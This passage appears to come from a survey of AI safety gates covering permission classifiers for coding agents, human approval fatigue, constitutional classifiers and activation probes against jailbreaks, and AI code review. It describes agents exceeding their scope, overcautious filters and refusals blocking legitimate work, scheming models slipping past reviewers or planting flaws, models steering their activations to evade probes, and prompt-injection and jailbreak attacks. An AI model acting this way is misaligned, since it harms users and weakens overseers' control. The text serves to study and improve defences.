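The prompt-injection figure covers three kinds of attack: running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. If the test also includes destructive deletion and tampering with data, recall falls to 90.2%, though OpenAI says the additional misses were mostly minor. The MonitoringBench score counts a run as caught if the reviewer would have rejected at least one action in it, which is easier than catching each one. OpenAI's 9.7% against Anthropic's 17% doesn't show that OpenAI did better, because OpenAI invented its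 overeager cases, while Anthropic used cases that had actually happened.

OpenAI measured the false rejection rate on requests that its own staff had approved, and the reviewer approved 99.1% of them. If the staff approved some bad requests out of habit, a reviewer would score better by approving those too.

Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review does not protect against a *scheming* model, one that pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless. It could also do damage inside the sandbox, for example by planting a subtle flaw in the code, without the action ever reaching the reviewer. Auto mode leaves a similar opening because it doesn't review project edits. Anthropic tuned its classifier mainly to catch overeager behavior and honest mistakes, because it doesn't currently see models pursuing their own goals in practice.

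Auto-review remains a choice. Unless users switch it on, OpenAI's settings still send approval requests to them.

### People at the prompt

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and we can't infer carelessness from that rate alone. But Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Some of that gap surely arises because users often reject a plan to get the work done another way, not because they think the plan is dangerous.

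Some of this is probably due to what the approval prompt shows. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, finds that plans and displays of file changes give people the most information for deciding. Most prompts in actual products show only a raw one-line command. A prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but whoever approves it permits everything in that script.

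*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) takes that example from a collection of 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned off the approval prompts, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effects (some reports fit both groups). The reports show that many users deal with tiresome prompts by turning them off, but because they cover only accidents, they can't show how often people review well.

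The companies' own data show the same pattern. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written their own rules for allowing shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules among OpenAI's staff, including one that let Codex start another copy of itself with no restrictions.

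### The study of 1,053 testers

Measuring how well people review commands requires knowing which commands are bad. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a prepared environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's response. Nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

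The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic reports that auto mode alone caught 800 and the testers alone caught 6, so 137 were caught by both.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode's classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed. Their review was therefore weakest where a second check was needed, although six cases are too few to put much weight on this difference.

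People also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's refusal rate stayed flat.

There are good reasons to doubt that 13.6% is the human rate. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result in the post that announced the new default. The testers worked on a project that wasn't theirs, so they would have lost nothing if a database had been destroyed. A programmer working on their own project might well recognize the name of their production server. The comparison also leaves out false rejections.

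Most importantly, the study compares the classifier with habitual clicking, not with careful review. In its launch account, Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every command carefully, and in the August post it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a company article about three customers, describes an engineer at the payroll firm Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each call by hand when a session touches live infrastructure.

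Anthropic's field data support the study's finding but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users had also chosen their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

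Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of AI agents, accepted that constant approval requests don't lead to safe behavior. He pointed out that stopping 89% of dangerous commands still lets 11% run, and he asked for independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

### Other evidence on approval fatigue

In an experiment outside Anthropic, Yan (2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as reading the user's bank transactions while planning a trip. Participants who were asked to approve or deny each action separately blocked 59.6% of these seven, more than four times the testers' rate.

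Several differences could explain this. Yan's prompts described each action in plain words, with the data, recipient or amount involved. The session ended after 18 prompts. More than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so participants had reason to stay alert, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one bad command among dozens of ordinary ones. However, the actions in Yan's study were also milder, which may have made participants more willing to approve them. Thirty of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, perhaps because they were glad of the help. The quality of human review seems to depend heavily on what the prompt shows and how rare the bad cases are.

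One group in Yan's study wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. This gave people a chance to decide in a calm moment, but most put the decision off, choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that these rules sent back to them. The group blocked about 40% of the overreach, the least of any group.

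The decline over a session has less support from evidence outside Anthropic. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, hypothesizes that they review requests less closely as the number of requests grows. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. If so, a tool that uses past approvals to decide what to allow automatically could allow actions that the user approved only because they were tired or rushed.

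*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention falls with every request. It finds that sending every risky action to that reviewer can be less safe than sending only some. The model assumes this fatigue, so the result doesn't show how quickly real people tire, but it does undercut the common belief that more human approval must mean more safety.

### Independent tests of the classifiers

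Researchers outside the companies have concentrated on vague requests, which these gates handle badly. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests with a clear goal but an unclear target or scope, such as cancelling jobs or cleaning up files. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the intended scope. Of 253 actions that changed something, 93 never reached the classifier, because the agent made them by editing project files. Even among the 160 that did, the false acceptance rate was 70.3% and the false rejection rate was 31.9%. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they chose unusually ambiguous tasks.

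In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same requests through newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and through Alibaba's Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*). The three gates approved 54%, 93% and 80% of out-of-scope actions, respectively. None blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than in-scope ones. Claude Code's gate blocked 46% of out-of-scope actions and 37% of in-scope ones.

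In one benchmark case, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of work tickets without saying whose. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the gate approves. The benchmark's answer key allows deleting only the user's own files, but nobody had told the agent or the gate this. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

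Yang and colleagues then added a short statement to each request, naming the environment, owner and part of the project that the agent could touch. They submitted the same recorded actions to the gates again, with and without the statement.

| Gate | False acceptance, original request | False acceptance, scope stated | False rejection, original request | False rejection, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
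| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

(Claude Code's first figure differs from the 54% above because verdicts vary between runs; the same 24 actions produced 13, 10 and 16 misses on three occasions.) Both kinds of error fell, even though a gate that blocks more bad actions usually blocks more good ones too. This happened because the gates had lacked information, not because they had been too lenient. The agents benefited even more, proposing no out-of-scope action in 384 runs when they repeated the tasks with the scope stated.

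Information missing from the benchmark doesn't explain all of the gates' misses. A validator that can't tell whose files an agent may delete can still block the deletion, as Anthropic prescribes in its own account for "clean up old branches". The improved figures are also a best case, because Yang and colleagues took the statements from the answer key, and real users will forget to mention some things.

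Stronger models didn't make the gates reliable. Codex's gate missed 77 of 84 bad actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to one when Yang and colleagues substituted Claude Opus 5.5, but only because that model refused to answer any of the second-stage requests, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. The substitution also raised the number of wrong blocks on a separate set of 224 legitimate calls from 23 to 134.

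Some of the errors that Codex still made when the scope was stated came from its decision rule, which let its reviewer approve actions it had recognized the user hadn't permitted. The reviewer rates an action's authorization and risk separately. It approved 16 of the 30 actions that it rated poorly authorized and medium risk, usually noting that the effect was small or reversible.

All of these errors arose without an attacker. To test deliberate attacks, Anthropic commissioned the testing firm Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injections ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. The Claude result is mostly due to the agents rather than the gate, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off. Against the OpenAI model, 19.03%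 succeeded with neither reviewer nor sandbox, so the two together prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier more directly by inserting synthetic bad actions into real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate on these actions fell from 12% to 7%. Willison described an attack that he thought no version of auto mode could stop. A package's instructions tell the agent to fetch model files before running the tests. The agent's command looks like ordinary setup, but the program that fetches the files steals the user's data.

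### After a denial

When either gate blocks a call, the agent receives a refusal instead of the tool's result, along with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. Codex also includes the reviewer's rationale, while Claude Code usually names only the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". A wrong block therefore leads to a retry instead of ending the session. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of its denials.

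Wrong blocks are common enough for this to matter. Vorwerck cites a team at Gusto that found a denial in roughly 10% of its sessions as evidence that the classifier was useful. It may have been, but wrong blocks alone could also produce that figure. At a false rejection rate of 0.4% per call, a session of just 26 harmless calls has a one-in-ten chance of at least one wrong block.

Explaining a denial is risky because the agent also learns what to avoid next time. As *Let the Agent Do It?* notes, agents are designed to look for another path after a refusal, and the gate may not cover that path, such as an edit to a project file. Each new attempt also gives the gate another chance to make a mistake. Both products therefore limit the number of refusals.

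| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals in a row | 3 | 3 |
| Other limit | 20 in a session | 10 in the last 50 reviews of one turn |
| What happens at the limit | Returns to asking the user | Stops the current turn |

The second limit is necessary because a single approval resets the first, so an agent that mixed harmless requests with bad ones would never get three refusals in a row. Under Codex's version, an agent that had every sixth request refused would still be able to continue indefinitely, because it would reach at most nine refusals in any 50 requests.

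Users can overrule a denial in both products. OpenAI says that in Codex the override covers one retry of that exact action, and that the reviewer is told of the user's approval but may still refuse. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of public incidents with coding agents, includes three episodes in which a tool blocked something the user had clearly authorized and gave the user no way to proceed.

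Escalation assumes that someone is there to answer. For a few of the worst commands, such as deleting the user's home folder, Claude Code skips the classifier and asks the person directly. In the terminal, the prompt shows a two-minute countdown, and Claude Code denies the command if nobody responds. At launch, a fully unattended run ended when it reached the refusal limit. Now, according to Anthropic's documentation, the action is still blocked but the agent keeps working, which means it can try again.

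If someone is there, they face far fewer prompts, three instead of 720 in OpenAI's snapshot. But Yan's experiment gives little sign that people read prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them. In one group, a model approved eight of the 18 actions itself and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. People still approved 46% of those seven, slightly more than in the group that had to answer all 18 prompts.

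## Filtering a chatbot's answers against written rules

A chatbot that only answers questions makes no tool calls, so any harm comes from its text, and a gate has to stop that text before the user sees it. Auto mode treats the user's words as the best evidence of what an agent may do, but a chatbot's user may be trying to get a forbidden answer. AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but some users look for inputs, called *jailbreaks*, that get around this training.

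### From written rules to a filter

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a filter against jailbreaks. It starts from a *constitution*, a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, the list permits recipes for mustard but forbids recipes for mustard gas. Claude uses the constitution to write many sample questions and answers in every category. Anthropic translates samples into other languages, rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and adds harmless questions from a contractor so that the filter doesn't learn to block too much. It then trains two classifiers on the samples: an input classifier that judges the user's question and an output classifier that judges Claude's answer.

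Some categories need outside experts. For nuclear weapons, Anthropic used a list of warning signs from the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. If a new kind of attack appears, Anthropic can revise the constitution, generate new samples and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model. But because the classifiers learn from examples, they may misjudge a case the written rule plainly covers. The rule-based gates described earlier avoid this problem because they apply their rules exactly.

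The name "constitutional classifier" is easy to confuse with Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022. Constitutional AI also starts from written principles, but it uses them to train the proposer. The model criticizes and rewrites its own answers using the principles, then learns from the rewritten answers and from an AI's judgements of which answers follow the principles better. This makes bad proposals rarer, but it puts no check between the trained model's answer and the user. A constitutional classifier leaves the main model unchanged and decides whether the model's answer may reach the user.

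Anthropic has used both training and classifiers on Claude, and one of its tests separates their effects to some extent. Of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against Claude's training alone, and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers on. The classifiers therefore caught about 95% of the attacks that got past the training, for a false acceptance rate of about 5%.

Human participants did better than the machine-written attacks. In a week-long public challenge, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight forbidden questions. Four succeeded on all eight, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that works across most questions in a field. Anthropic worries most about these because an attacker who has one doesn't have to start again with each new question.

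### Answers released a few words at a time

Chatbots usually stream their answers, displaying the text while the model is still writing it. The model produces text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the classifier checks them in batches. The system commits each batch separately. If the classifier detects the harm in the tenth batch, it can withhold that batch and stop the answer, but the user has already read the first nine. Clearing the screen doesn't remove any copy the user has made.

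Streaming also forces the classifier to decide early, when a harmful answer may still look the same as a harmless one. The system could avoid this by holding back the whole answer until the classifier has checked it, but users would have to wait.

For one test in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) graded the harm in each complete answer but counted the attack as stopped if the classifier raised an alarm at any point, even in the last sentence. They acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks succeed.

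In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured the delay with a filter they built for Beam, a model made by their company, Reflection AI. They ran the filter on 2,828 recorded sessions that contained harmful hacking requests or help. In 795 of them (28%), the first alarm came after the first harmful passage had ended, and in another 168 no alarm came. The first harmful passage can be the user's own request, so a late alarm doesn't always mean the user had already received harmful help.

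A streaming filter is a gate only if the system holds each batch of text until the filter's verdict arrives. When Alfano and colleagues did this with 64 simultaneous users, the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, which few people would notice. *Undercurrent* (2026), a system for attaching such filters to running models, distinguishes inline filters, which can abort an answer, from asynchronous ones, which run alongside the model without delaying it. An asynchronous filter that can't stop the text is a monitor rather than a gate, however accurate it is.

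### Reading question and answer together

In Anthropic's first system, the output classifier checked only the answer. Cunningham and colleagues found attacks that looked harmless when a filter checked only half the exchange. Disguising a request this way also has a drawback for the attacker, because the main model has more trouble with it. Claude's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one such attack, but only to 49% under another. The difference worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

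A single *exchange classifier* replaced the two classifiers. It judges the question first, then each batch of the answer together with the question. The existing input classifier, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, did this job well without special training. But it was larger than the old output classifier and now had to read every answer, so the filter used 50% more computation.

Anthropic compared the designs by paying outside testers to attack them, a practice called *red-teaming*. Testers could earn up to $35,000 for finding a strategy that got detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Language models graded each answer against a list of points from an unguarded model's answer. An answer succeeded if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's, and a strategy that succeeded on at least six of the eight questions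 counted as a serious vulnerability.

Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the separate filters (about 19 per million) and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier (about 9 per million). The second rate is about half the first, but the comparison rests on only 15 vulnerabilities. If the two designs were equally easy to break, we would expect about four of the 15 to come from the exchange classifier, given its share of the queries, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about a quarter of the time. This calculation assumes the queries are independent, but one determined tester may send thousands of variations on the same idea. The designs also guarded different models, though Cunningham and colleagues don't think this mattered much.

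### A cheap first stage

Running the exchange classifier on all traffic took a lot of compute, so the researchers put a lighter model in front of it. This first stage reads every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10%, to a second classifier built on the newer Claude Haiku 4.5. As in Anthropic's gate for tool calls, the researchers set the first stage to err on the side of flagging.

The first-stage model is about a third the size of the second. If a second-stage reading uses 1 unit of compute, an average exchange uses about 0.33 units for the first reading plus 0.10 for the occasional second. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total, so any large further reduction in compute had to come from there.

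The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. However, the newer second-stage classifier used three times less compute than the old one, so everything else, including the cascade, contributed a factor of only about 1.8.

### Reading the main model's activations

To make the first stage almost free, the researchers replaced it with a *linear probe*. While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. These numbers encode what the model has worked out about the text so far. The system normally discards them after use, but a probe combines them into a score:

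$$p_t=\sigma\!\left(W^{\top}\psi_t+b\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight from the list $W$, then adds up the results and a constant $b$. The function $\sigma$ turns the sum into an estimated probability of harm between 0 and 1. Training sets only the weights and the constant. For example, if the activations are 2, −1 and 0.5, the weights are 1, 0.5 and 2, and the constant is −1.5, then the sum is 1 and the probability is 0.73.

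A real probe uses far more numbers. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

A single odd token can produce a high score, so the system averages scores over neighboring tokens before acting on them. Training is harder, because each sample exchange has only one label, harmful or harmless, while the probe has to score every token. Suppose two answers open with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to something forbidden. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe towards 50% throughout the shared paragraph. The researchers instead gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe already scores highest, which lets it score the opening as harmless and raise its score when the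 harm begins. Alfano and colleagues solved the problem by labeling each passage separately, and in matched trials their probes located harmful passages much better than probes trained on one label per session.

In the finished system, the probe checks all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to the Haiku 4.5 classifier. The final decision depends on a weighted average of the two raw scores (the sums before $\sigma$ is applied), with 55% of the weight on the probe. Anthropic tested the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which recorded verdicts without acting on them. Out of 100,000 exchanges, the probe would escalate about 5,500, and the system would clear 99% of those and block the remaining 50 or so.

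### How much the system improved

| Design | Computing cost (separate filters = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Traffic refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

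Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold cost reduction relative to the exchange classifier, the most expensive of the four designs. Relative to the separate filters, the reduction is about 29-fold, which is still enough to change what a company can afford. The first generation added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, while Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the new system's addition at roughly 1%.

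The improvement in refusals is smaller than the 87% drop Anthropic reports. That figure compares the new flag rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% Anthropic reported for the first generation. The 0.38% was an increase in refusals, about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and was not statistically significant. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design on real traffic, it refused 0.073%. Compared with that rate, the drop is about a third. The final system flags slightly more than the two designs before it.

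A flag rate differs from a false rejection rate because it also counts harmful exchanges that were correctly flagged. But almost all traffic is harmless, so the false rejection rate can't be much above 0.05%.

The final system had one vulnerability in more than 1,700 hours of attacks, which is weak evidence that it is safer than the cascade without the probe. At the separate filters' rate, its 198,000 queries would have produced three or four vulnerabilities. There is stronger evidence that the three newer designs, which all judge the answer in light of the question, are together safer than the separate filters. They had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and a total that low would occur by chance less than 5% of the time if they were no safer. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight test questions partway through and gave testers sample questions with their grading lists, which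 should have made the later attacks easier.

No tester in the reward program found a universal jailbreak of the last two designs, but experts outside the program found some for the cascade without the probe, using automated tools and considerable effort. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of safety research, reported the first fully automated universal jailbreak of constitutional classifiers in early 2026. The filters make such attacks hard to find, but Anthropic can't assume that none exists.

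### What a probe gains and risks

Apart from its price, the main advantage of a probe is that it reads the proposer's interpretation of the text. To answer a disguised request, the main model generally has to work out what the request means, and the activations may carry this meaning even when the words look innocent. Anthropic argues that attackers will find it harder to manipulate a model's internal states than its output. Its tests offer some support. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe did nearly as well as the Haiku 4.5 classifier, and the two together did better than either alone. Their scores were also less closely correlated than those of two separate classifiers, which suggests that they make different mistakes. (A later section discusses validators whose mistakes coincide with the proposer's.)

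The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers. In a cascade, the second stage can correct most of these errors, so a probe works better as a first stage than on its own.

Google DeepMind developed a similar design for Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect hacking requests in users' prompts. A very low or very high probe score settles the classification, and prompts with scores in between go to a language model. This cascade made fewer errors than the language model alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, and Google has since put probes into its public Gemini products. But probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones until the researchers changed the probes' design, and none of the improvements helped much against attackers who adapted to the filter.

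By November 2026, Alfano and colleagues had a probe that seemed to beat full language models. With both filters set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a calibration set, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large open model that read the text. The gap was much smaller when counting only whether each filter flagged the session at all, at 94.1% and 92.6%. The probe's main advantage is locating the harm within a session, which matters for stopping an answer in time. It had also trained on labels from the same automated judge that produced the test labels. On single requests from an outside benchmark, the language models were better when false alarms had to be rare.

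A 5% false alarm rate would be far too high for a public chatbot. When set to a 1% false alarm rate, the probe caught 80% of harmful sessions. The calibration sessions were deliberately difficult, though. On 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, the 5% setting flagged only 0.56%.

The probe's close tie to the proposer also creates risks. A probe works only with the model it was trained on, and an outside auditor can't run it without access to that model's activations. If the proposer doesn't represent something as dangerous, its activations may give the probe nothing to detect. The proposer might also hide the signal. In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) found that most of the 25 open models they tested could partly control their own activations when told to, sometimes well enough to evade a probe in simple tasks. Alfano and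 colleagues tested their probe only on misuse by people, not against a model trying to evade it.

### A weaker answer instead of a refusal

Since June 2026, Anthropic has used its filters to choose which model answers. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Claude Fable 5 automatically hands certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and copying AI models to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. The user still gets an answer, but from a model that can't complete the most dangerous tasks. When the filters wrongly reject a request, the user therefore gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none.

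The effect is clearest in hacking tests. Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8, which Anthropic attributes to the classifiers catching the requests. Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, scores far higher. These scores show that the filter recognizes ordinary hacking tasks, which is easier than recognizing a jailbreak.

Because a false alarm does less harm, Anthropic could block more. At launch, Anthropic acknowledged that it had tuned the filters to be cautious and that harmless requests would sometimes trigger them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related handovers by about 85%, so that questions about symptoms or lab results would reach the stronger model far more often. We can't tell from that figure alone whether the filter became more accurate or just more lenient.

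Anthropic kept a wide safety margin in its hacking filters when it released Fable 5.1, because the model was more capable. Anthropic says the filters produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but will still block some harmless work. This mainly affects people who defend computer systems, since their requests often look much like an attacker's.

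## Reviewing code before it is merged

A code change does nothing until somebody merges it into the shared program, so it can wait hours or days for review, while a chatbot's filter has a fraction of a second to judge each batch of text. Programmers have long used that time to review each other's changes, and AI models now do much of this reviewing.

### The pull request

A *pull request* proposes merging the changes on one branch into another, usually the main branch, which holds the shared program. As GitHub's *About pull requests* explains, the author makes the changes on a separate branch and then opens the pull request. Automated checks, such as tests, run against the changes, and colleagues comment on particular lines. The author revises the code in response, and someone merges it once it has the required reviews and passes the required checks.

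Merging is the commitment point. Before the merge, a bug on the author's branch affects nobody else. Afterwards, colleagues get the bug when they next update their own branches, and customers get it with the next release. A team can *revert* a merge by making a second change that undoes the first. In Gray's terms, this is a compensating transaction. It restores the code, but not any customer records that the faulty code deleted.

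A project's settings determine whether a reviewer is a gate. According to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*, a reviewer can comment, approve or request changes, and administrators can require approvals before anyone merges. GitHub's own AI reviewer, Copilot, is an adviser by default because it only comments, and GitHub's *Copilot code review* says these comments don't count towards the required approvals.

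Since September 2026, teams have also been able to let Copilot approve pull requests. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), these approvals count towards the number a project requires. If that number is one, a change could reach the main branch without human review. GitHub cancels the approval if the author adds changes, so nobody can get a harmless version approved and then merge a different one.

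### What a review agent does

Suppose a pull request adds a function that should open files only in the folder `/safedir`. The function checks that the requested path begins with `/safedir`. A review agent reads the *diff*, the list of lines added and removed. It searches the rest of the project for code that calls the function and finds that users can supply the path. It then runs the function with the path `/safedir-private/passwords.txt`, which also begins with `/safedir`, and the file opens. The agent reports the faulty line and the path that passed the check, and suggests a stricter check.

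The faulty function comes from OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), which introduced CriticGPT, a forerunner of today's review agents. CriticGPT critiqued ChatGPT's code to help the people who rated ChatGPT's answers during training. To create examples, OpenAI had people insert bugs into the code and write feedback as if they had just found them. The same people could then easily tell whether a critique had caught the inserted bug. Reviewers with CriticGPT's help outperformed those without it 60% of the time.

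CriticGPT also invented bugs, and making it search more aggressively for real bugs led it to invent more. OpenAI trained it on fairly short answers and focused on errors that a critic can point to in one place.

Today's agents can search a whole project and run its code. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) recorded how ten models worked as reviewers. The agents spent 75% of their turns reading and searching and only 8% running code.

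### When a comment is worth making

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the reviewer that OpenAI trained for Codex. They wanted it to report a finding only if the expected benefit outweighed the expected cost:

$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}}-C_{\text{verify}}-P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false alarm}}>0.$$

Here $C_{\text{saved}}$ is the loss that a correct finding prevents, $C_{\text{verify}}$ is the effort of having a person check it, and $C_{\text{false alarm}}$ is the further harm from a wrong one, such as lost trust. Suppose a bug would take up 60 minutes later, checking the finding takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm does further harm equivalent to 20 minutes. A finding with a 60% chance of being right is worth 36 − 10 − 8 = 18 minutes. The reviewer should report a finding like this unless its chance of being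 right is below 37.5%. A spelling mistake in a private notebook is almost certainly real, but if correcting it saves one minute and checking the finding takes two, the reviewer should leave it out.

Trębacz and colleagues let the reviewer miss a few more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. That makes sense when the reviewer only gives advice, but one that can block changes to a payment system would need a different balance. The formula allows for this by requiring less certainty before the reviewer reports a bug when missing it would do more harm. OpenAI makes the opposite choice when it trains models to write code. The automated checks used in training can be oversensitive, since no developer has to read each false alarm.

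Most earlier AI reviewers received only the diff, sometimes with a little of the surrounding code. When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 the whole project and let it run code, it caught more critical problems and also raised fewer false alarms. As with the gates for tool calls, better information reduced both kinds of error. (A later section covers what a validator needs to see.)

By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. The share was 46% on pull requests written entirely by Codex and 53% on those written by people. An author may ignore a correct comment or make a harmless change to satisfy a wrong one, so these figures don't measure how many comments were correct. They also leave out bugs the reviewer missed.

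To study missed bugs, Trębacz and colleagues gave the reviewer code containing problems that an earlier review model had found and people had confirmed. The reviewer found more of these bugs in human-written code than in Codex's code. Its performance dropped faster on Codex's code when they reduced how much it could reason.

The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so the reviewer may be overlooking the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. (A later section describes controlled tests of this.) The bugs in Codex's code may also be harder to find. Trębacz and colleagues conclude from the rates of useful comments that oversight hasn't weakened meaningfully, but the lower recovery rate is a reason for doubt. The test can't measure how well the reviewer catches bugs that no earlier model had noticed.

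### Bugs that people found and fixed

Yang and colleagues built the benchmark CRBugBench from bugs that people had found and fixed in real projects. Of its 1,800 tasks, 1,000 come from 98 open-source projects. In half of these, a human reviewer pointed out the bug and the author fixed it before merging. In the other half, the bug got past review, and the researchers found it by taking a later fix and using the version history to trace the lines it changed back to the pull request that introduced them. Language models filtered out style complaints and mistaken matches.

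The other 800 tasks come from two private code collections at one large company. When the researchers checked a sample of 40 tasks by hand, 37 contained a real bug that a reviewer could have detected.

In each task, the agent receives the project as it was at the time, along with the pull request's title, description and diff. Nobody tells it that there is a bug. It writes a list of findings with the most severe first, and three language models vote on whether any finding matches the known bug.

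On the open-source tasks, the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the bugs within its top five findings, for about $3 per review. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, caught 47.7%. Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found and 64.2% of those they had missed. The 64.2% figure is more useful to a team that already reviews code by hand, because it estimates what the agent would add.

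Yang and colleagues report that human reviewers and the agent together would catch 82.1% of the 1,000 bugs in their benchmark. The human share was fixed by the benchmark's design, which combined 500 bugs that reviewers had caught with 500 they had missed. The agent caught 321 of the missed bugs (64.2%), which brings the total to 821. But no people worked alongside an agent in this test, so the figure holds only if developers would read and believe every correct finding.

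CRBugBench can't provide a false rejection rate, because every pull request in it contains a known bug. Opus 5 reported about six findings per pull request. Some of the findings beyond the known bug may be real bugs that nobody noticed, and others may be false alarms. A team that blocked every pull request with at least one finding would probably block many good ones.

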